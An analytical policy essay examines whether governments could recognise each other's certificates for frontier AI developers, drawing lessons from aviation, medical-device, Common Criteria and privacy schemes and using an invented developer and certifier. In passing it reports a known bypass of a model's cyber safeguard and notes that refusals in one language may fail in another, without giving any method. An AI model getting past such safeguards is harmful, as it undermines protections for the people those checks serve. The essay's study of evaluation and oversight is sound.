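An aircraft maker needs approval in every country where airlines will register its planes. Under bilateral aviation safety agreements, the authority in the country where the company designs the plane does most of the safety review. Other authorities then "validate" its certificate, looking mainly at unusual features and at points where their rules differ. The United States has such agreements with the EU, Canada, Brazil and Japan, among others. The EU agreement has been in force since 2011.

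Validation can be quick. The FAA certified the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it later that month. After a second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA's judgement. China grounded the plane the next day, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day it saw no basis for grounding the plane, but grounded it on 13 March.

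In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes to the 737 MAX itself and carry out its own wider review. The FAA cleared the plane to fly in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021, after its own test flights. It added conditions, including a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning that might distract them. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023.

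Regulators withdrew their trust in the foreign certificate only after two fatal crashes. They had never promised to accept a foreign certificate regardless of what happened afterwards, and the mutual recognition agreements survived. EASA announced that it would examine later Boeing designs more closely.

### One audit for five medical device regulators

A company that sells heart monitors in several countries may have to show each country's regulator that its factory controls quality properly. The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets it do this with a single audit. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the programme, which began as a pilot in 2014 and started full operation in 2017.

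The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the five regulators have recognised. Auditors check the company against ISO 13485, an international standard for managing the quality of medical devices, and against the extra requirements of each country where it sells. They do a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between. They grade each fault on a common scale from 1 to 5 and must alert the regulators within five working days if they find a serious danger to the public. The regulators share the work of assessing the auditing organisations and observe some of their audits.

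Each regulator decides for itself how to use the report. Canada has required most manufacturers to go through the programme since 2019. The FDA uses the audits in place of its routine inspections, but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a particular problem. The programme provides most of the savings of mutual recognition without requiring any of the five regulators to approve a device because another has done so.

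The Medical Device Single Audit Program was easier to set up because all five countries already had requirements close to ISO 13485. New FDA rules that incorporate the standard took effect in February 2026. The EU takes part only as an observer and still requires its own notified bodies to assess most devices that carry more than a low risk.

### Common Criteria and the limit on recognised levels

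The Common Criteria are international rules for checking whether the security features work in products that governments buy, such as firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries accept these certificates under a recognition arrangement that began in 1998, although only some of them issue certificates. Members periodically examine each other's certification bodies.

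The examination has seven levels of depth, from level 1, where the laboratory mostly tests whether the product does what its documents claim, to level 7, where the developer must provide a mathematical proof of important parts of the design. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they reduced the general limit to level 2. They still recognise certificates up to level 4 if the product meets the detailed requirements and passes the tests that governments, laboratories and companies have agreed on for that kind of product.

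The lower limit solved the problem of inconsistent evaluations. At higher levels, laboratories depend more on expert judgement, so two of them can reach different conclusions about the same design, and a level 4 certificate from one country might represent much more work than one from another. Agreed tests for each kind of product make results easier to compare. Several European countries recognised higher levels among themselves, particularly for smart cards, where a small group of laboratories had worked together for years.

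The arrangement also allows for national security. A government can reject a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own law, and it usually imposes further checks on systems that handle secrets.

### A privacy certificate with few takers

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules are the closest example of a certificate for a company's conduct. Members of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, launched the original scheme in 2011. In 2022 the United States, Japan, Canada and others set up a separate forum to open the scheme to countries outside APEC. The new forum had nine members when it began offering its own certificates in June 2025.

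A company applies to an "accountability agent", a certifier that the members have approved. The company must show that it meets 50 requirements, such as telling people why it collects their data and keeping the data secure. The certifier rechecks the company every year. If a certified company breaks its promises, a privacy regulator in the member country can take action under national law.

The certificate shows that a company meets the forum's requirements, but the company must still obey each country's privacy law. Japan and Singapore accept it as a legal basis for sending personal data abroad, but the EU does not, so a company with European customers needs other arrangements for their data. By the early 2020s only a few dozen companies had obtained certificates under the original scheme. Such low uptake is unsurprising if the certificate costs money and replaces few other obligations.

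Oversight of the certifiers has been a problem too. In 2014 TRUSTe, the first certifier approved under the original APEC scheme, settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised under its own privacy seals. Members that accepted APEC certificates from TRUSTe were relying on the same company, although the case did not concern those certificates.

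### What made recognition last

Similar rules make an agreement easier. The EU and the United States agreed on mutual recognition for marine equipment in 2004 without much difficulty, because both already followed the International Maritime Organization's requirements. They had no common requirements for electrical safety. But even when rules are similar, a political dispute can end recognition for some products. Switzerland had kept its medical device rules close to the EU's so that each could accept the other's assessments. When new EU rules took effect on 26 May 2021, the EU would not update the agreement, because the two sides were in a wider dispute about their relationship. Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) reports that Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the same obligations as those from any other non-EU country, though a new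 package of agreements may restore recognition. The two sides continued to recognize each other's inspections of medicine factories throughout the dispute.

Mutual recognition also works better when a product changes slowly enough that its certificate still applies to the version in use. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and obtained a level 4 Common Criteria certificate for it in October 2002. By then its successor, Windows XP, had been on sale for a year, and Microsoft had issued many security updates for Windows 2000. The certificate covered a specified version, and customers who kept their systems up to date would already have been running a different one.

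Yet telecommunications equipment also changes quickly, and its annex was one of the few that worked. Companies had already agreed on many of the standards because their devices needed to connect with one another, so laboratories could run the same tests on each new model. Correia de Brito and colleagues consider regular exchanges between regulators indispensable in such a fast-moving sector. Agreed tests may therefore matter more than a stable product, and frontier AI has few such tests.

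Regulators also need to keep inspecting one another. The annexes on medicines and medical devices failed after neither side completed the exercises that would have built trust. When the FDA and its European counterparts observed each other's work for several years, they reached an agreement that has lasted. A single assessment at the start would soon have gone out of date, because a good inspectorate can lose its staff or its independence.

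Such inspections can still miss a single bad decision, as they did with the 737 MAX. The FAA and EASA knew each other well, and ICAO audits how states oversee aviation, but none of this alerted foreign regulators to the problem with the flight control software. To find it, they would have needed to examine the riskiest parts of the aircraft themselves, even if that delayed approval.

Finally, governments are more willing to accept foreign assessments if they can stop accepting them. China and the EU did not need American permission to ground the 737 MAX. But recognition is useless if a government keeps too much freedom. OSHA insisted on its own visits, so the electrical annex was no faster than the ordinary procedure. The freedom to stop also creates a risk for companies, which in the Swiss case could lose access to a market for reasons unrelated to their products. The medicines agreement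 handles this better because both sides normally accept the other's inspections, but either can send its own inspectors if it has a reason to.

The freedom to make its own safety decisions is much less useful to a country that has dismissed its experts to save money. EASA could decide for itself when the repaired 737 MAX was safe because it had its own engineers and test pilots. A regulator without them could still have grounded the plane, but it would have had to rely on someone else's judgment about when to let it fly again.

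## What stands in the way of recognising AI certificates across countries

No government has yet had to decide whether to rely on a foreign certificate for a frontier AI developer, so an invented case has to serve. Tamarack, a developer in Seattle, hires Corbel, an American certifier. After two months at the company, Corbel issues a certificate with three findings:

- Tamarack controls who can copy its models' files.
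- It has kept the promises in its published safety framework for the past year.
- With its safeguards on, its newest model, Tamarack 4, stayed within Corbel's limits on helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Tamarack doesn't want to repeat the examination everywhere it does business, so it asks the EU, Japan and Illinois to accept the certificate.

### What each could accept today

EU recognition depends on what Tamarack sells. For a face recognition system that must be assessed by a notified body, Article 39 of the AI Act lets the EU authorise an assessor from outside the EU if its country has an agreement with the EU and it meets the requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States has no annex on AI, so Corbel does not qualify. Corbel could open a subsidiary in an EU country and apply there,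 or work as a subcontractor for a European notified body, which would remain responsible for the result.

Neither route would help with Tamarack 4 itself, because notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models. Tamarack could still use Corbel's tests for part of its report to the AI Office, since the EU's Code of Practice does not require independent evaluators to be European. The AI Office could then ask for more or run its own tests.

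Japan would be the easiest country to satisfy. Its 2025 AI law mainly directs the government to promote the technology. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but the law sets no penalties and requires no approval before release. A Japanese ministry could already count Corbel's certificate in Tamarack's favour when buying AI services. However, Tamarack can sell in Japan without a certificate, so Japan's recognition would not give it access to a new market.

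Corbel's second finding is close to what the yearly audit in Illinois must establish from 2028. The state will still require the report its own act describes, but Tamarack could probably hire Corbel for both jobs and reuse many of the interviews and records.

| | Security of model files | Promises in the framework | Tests of Tamarack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Supporting evidence for the AI Office | Supporting evidence for the AI Office | Could count as the independent evaluation |
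| Japan | Welcome, but not required | Welcome, but not required | Welcome, but not required |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Relevant to the promises Tamarack made about security | Close to what the audit must establish | Relevant if Tamarack had promised to run such tests |

Tamarack could therefore reuse much of Corbel's evidence, but no law in these places would treat Corbel's conclusion as settling anything.

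### Different aims and no agreed pass mark

Recognition is difficult partly because the three laws have different purposes. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Corbel did not test for the last two. The Illinois law is meant to establish whether Tamarack did what it said it would, and Japan's is largely meant to get more people to use AI.

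The single audit shared by five medical device regulators is a good model. Corbel could examine security, incident reporting and the main dangerous capabilities once for all countries, then add a module on manipulation for the EU. But governments might agree only on the easiest parts. Tamarack would then have a common certificate for its paperwork and still face separate examinations of its model.

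Even governments that worry about the same danger have no agreed limit for it. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test it developed with the US government's testing centre, now called CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test contains 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

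An official can't tell from either figure whether a model would help a beginner make a weapon. If Corbel allowed scores up to 70% and the EU stopped at 60%, the best models would pass in Corbel and fail in the EU, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which limit was right. Governments could agree on a limit, but they would first need to measure the same thing in the same way.

### What the testing institutes have agreed on

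The government institutes that test AI have worked on this since November 2024. Their group, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises. In the pilot, the network reported, members tested one model on two software platforms, recorded their methods and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test and compared AI systems that grade answers with human graders. A model that refuses a dangerous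 request in English may not refuse it in Korean, so Corbel's English tests might be of little use to Seoul.

The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). UK AISI names participants from every network member except the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, so the United States may have taken part.

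These exercises have produced agreement on principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, estimate their uncertainty, and report enough detail for others to repeat the work. Members have not agreed on how to test a whole AI system rather than just a model, or on how flexible a common report template should be.

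The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance helps, but two competent assessors could follow it and still get different results. Corbel might spend a week adjusting its instructions until Tamarack 4 answers 70% of a set of questions about viruses correctly. Japan's institute might give every model the same plain instructions and get 45%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators score answers consistently and document each change to their method. How strictly evaluators standardise the instructions depends on what they want to learn.

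The guidance also covers only automated tests, mostly of capability, that use existing sets of questions. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, all of which Corbel's third finding requires. The network chose a sensible place to start, since new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, but the guidance is still far from setting a pass mark.

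AI safety tests become less reliable as they get harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together.

Formal standards are further behind. The only standard CEN and CENELEC have finished for the AI Act covers quality management and has no tests for frontier models. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has been working on a series about testing, ISO/IEC 42119, with a planned part on red-teaming. A shared method for attacking models would make Corbel's results easier to compare with others, but it would not set a limit on how many attacks may succeed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that the committee takes up work when its members approve a proposal,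 rather than setting its own agenda.

Two governments may reach agreement faster than a larger group. In July 2026 the Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to support interoperable standards for evaluating frontier AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The Korean institute's director said it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa". Such an agreement can make the institutes' tests match, but someone else in each government must decide whether to accept the results.

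### Evidence a foreign regulator cannot see

Corbel keeps some of its questions about biological weapons secret for good reason. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models become too closely fitted to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions the models have never seen. But Japan's institute can't repeat the test without seeing the questions. If some of them came from American intelligence, Corbel could not show them even to a friendly regulator. Tamarack might also object to sharing the transcripts, because they would reveal how its safeguards work.

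Foreign assessors could instead bring their own secret questions to Tamarack's offices and run them on secure computers there, taking away only the scores. The EU would learn how the model did on the EU's test without seeing Tamarack's methods. The computers would have to stop Tamarack from copying the questions, which is a difficult engineering problem. A regulator with only a score would also struggle to explain to a court why it had refused the model.

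Many countries could not send such a team anyway. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

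A group of countries could assess Corbel together and let the smaller ones rely on the result. This would make good use of scarce experts, and Corbel would deal with only one team. But if that team made a mistake, such as failing to notice that Corbel's tests were too easy, every country in the group would trust a flawed certificate.

### Who pays for a mistake, and how long a certificate lasts

Suppose Corbel's tests were too easy and missed a request that any thorough assessor would have tried. Criminals make that request and use Tamarack 4 to lock a hospital in Osaka out of its records. The hospital has bought nothing from Tamarack and has no contract with Corbel. It could sue Corbel in Japan, but if Corbel has no property there, an American court would have to enforce the judgment. European rules that apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 make software companies liable for defects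 much as other manufacturers are, but those rules are aimed at makers and importers rather than certifiers.

A recognition agreement could name the courts that would hear such a case and require Corbel to carry insurance. The AI Act already requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability. Insurance should work for ordinary losses, but a $50 million policy that might compensate one hospital would be far too small for an attack on a hundred.

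Timing is a more immediate problem. Corbel's examination took two months. If the EU and then Japan each spent six weeks checking it, Japan would finish five months after Corbel began. A developer that releases a new model every four months would already have replaced Tamarack 4.

The best remedy is for foreign assessors to join Corbel's examination from the start, so that each government has the same evidence and can decide at the same time. They would need access to Tamarack 4 before its release, and the US government showed in 2026 that it could block that access.

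### How access became a security question

A certificate helps other countries decide whether to trust an American developer, but in June 2026 the US government was considering whether it could trust foreigners with American models.

On 12 June the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then disabled both models for all users. Anthropic understood that the government knew of a way to bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Even Anthropic employees apparently needed a licence if they were not US citizens, since a later letter removed that requirement. A Canadian tester on Corbel's staff would presumably have needed one too, regardless of Corbel's competence.

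The order came three days before the G7 summit in Evian. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported on 16 June that the leaders had discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to advanced US AI models. According to The Straits Times, these partners could be countries or companies, which would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Accounts conflicted from the beginning. On the same day, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), in the partisan American outlet Human Events, relayed another report that the allies would get no access.

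The US government then eased the restrictions on its own. On 26 June Anthropic said it could again supply Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 of them, according to Reuters' source. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump administration rolls back part of Anthropic model ban* reports that the restrictions stayed in place for everyone else. The government lifted the controls on both models at the end of the month, but the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios article. Anthropic had said it would extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through its own programme, Project Glasswing.

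OpenAI was affected too, delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* calls this a de facto licensing regime and points out that the government had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Without such a standard, Tamarack could not know what Corbel would have to show to satisfy its own government, let alone a foreign one.

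As of early December 2026, the G7 does not appear to have adopted the trusted partners scheme or published any criteria for joining it. Company programmes and case-by-case American decisions have taken its place. In November the United States and nine other countries, including Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes it as a pact to protect AI technology and its supply chains. The declaration also divides countries into those Washington trusts and the rest, but it does not appear to give anyone access to models.

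By 12 October the White House had also dropped its September request that developers keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). It had reasoned that the United States should check the models first because their developers are American, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kommersant credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister for the reversal. This helps joint examinations, but a certification scheme can't depend on permission that may be withdrawn within a month.

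The EU could accept Corbel's tests in exchange for a promise from Washington that European hospitals and banks would get access to the models if they protected them well enough. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official, told Axios he wanted trusted partners involved so that countries apply similar standards in controlling the technology. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said EU legislation "is not up for negotiation". That need not rule out the bargain, since most mutual recognition agreements leave each side's rules unchanged.

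### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' statement of September or the Paris call of November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI. He also says the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful oversight, and his AI task force told developers in October to report security incidents. He objects mainly to foreign control of American companies and to rules that might make them lose their lead.

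China's position is almost the reverse. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai and open to all countries, and warned against a few countries and companies keeping AI to themselves. American limits on chip sales give China an obvious reason to dislike small groups of countries. A global organisation in Shanghai would also give it more influence than one that Western governments designed. This probably explains why China did not sign the Paris call. It is harder to explain why it did not sign the leaders' statement, which asked all UN members to explore a new institution.

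In September, the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). They are also setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Bessent said he did not expect their interests or approaches always to align (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

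Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has announced a joint test or offered to accept the other's assessments.

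This is roughly what *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* would have predicted in 2024. It compared three groups that could write standards for frontier AI. Countries that already cooperate, such as the signatories of that year's Seoul Declaration, could move quickly and agree on safety thresholds, but others might not regard the result as legitimate. The United States and China together would be better suited to writing standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. A group open to all would have the most legitimacy, but also the slowest procedures and the least expertise.

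Some Chinese organisations seem interested in more than incident warnings. Contributors to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution. The report calls for comparable evidence from safety tests and ways to check whether developers keep their commitments. This is evidence of what some experts want, but the report states that it does not represent any country's position, so it does not show what the Chinese government would sign.

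### What the G7 could do without them

A G7 scheme without China would still cover most of the best-known frontier developers, but one without American support would have to work through the other members' markets. Tamarack might welcome such a scheme even if its government did not, because one examination would cost less than several. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris call even though the US government did not.

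Control over market access gives these governments the most influence over models that a company wants to sell abroad. It would not affect a model that is not offered abroad, like Mythos 5.1, and it would work badly for models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones. Governments could handle downloadable models better by regulating their users. They could bar banks, hospitals and power companies from using uncertified models for important work, wherever the models were made, and inspectors who already visit these businesses could check that they comply.

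World Trade Organization rules limit how far an international certification scheme could favour its members. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, product requirements must not discriminate between foreign suppliers or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Governments must accept foreign assessment results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that those results give the same assurance as their own assessments. The agreement also favours rules based on international standards, but few exist yet for frontier AI.

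This agreement may not cover Tamarack 4, since it deals with goods and Tamarack's customers use the model over the internet. If a WTO panel treated the model as a service, a different agreement would apply. That agreement lets a country recognise certificates from some members and not others, as long as the country gives the others a fair chance to negotiate similar terms or show that their certificates deserve recognition.

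How the G7 chose its certifiers would matter a great deal under either agreement. Suppose Lantern, a fictional Chinese developer, has a certificate from a Chinese body. If Japan and the EU accepted Corbel and refused the Chinese certifier without examining it, China would have a strong complaint. Their refusal would be much easier to defend if they published their criteria, let anyone apply and turned the Chinese certifier down because it could not show that it was independent of its government. They would have to apply the same test to Corbel, and White House pressure on Corbel's findings could disqualify it too.

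China might not bring a case at the WTO. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can usually block the result by appealing. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that China could instead use its control of rare earths, which advanced industries need.

Government purchasing would be the safest place to start. The WTO's rules on technical barriers do not apply to the specifications governments set for their own purchases, and China has not joined the WTO's separate procurement agreement. Canada, Japan and the European members could agree to buy frontier AI for sensitive work only from certified developers and to accept one another's certifiers. Tamarack would then benefit from its certificate in Japan, where it now gains almost nothing. But governments buy only part of the AI that people use, and a developer that did not want their business could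 ignore the scheme.

### What would settle the matter

The institutes could test fairly soon whether countries can rely on each other's certificates at all. Three of them could each examine the same unreleased models, some with planted faults, and decide separately which should pass. If they agreed on nearly all the models, and for similar reasons, negotiators could probably settle on a common pass mark. If American and Japanese assessors kept reaching opposite conclusions about the same model, an agreement between their governments would not make their certificates equivalent.

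As a next test, the AI Office could take some risk and announce in advance that it would accept one part of a foreign examination, such as Corbel's work on security, without asking Tamarack to repeat it. It could check a sample afterwards. After two or three years it would know how often Corbel had missed something that European inspectors found.

The US government would also have to replace requests that it can reverse in a few weeks with a written rule on when foreign assessors may examine an American model and on what grounds it can refuse them. The clearest evidence that recognition works would come from how regulators handle a failure. If Corbel suspended Tamarack's certificate on a Monday, regulators in Brussels and Tokyo would need to have received the reasons and acted on them by Friday, rather than learning about the suspension from a newspaper.
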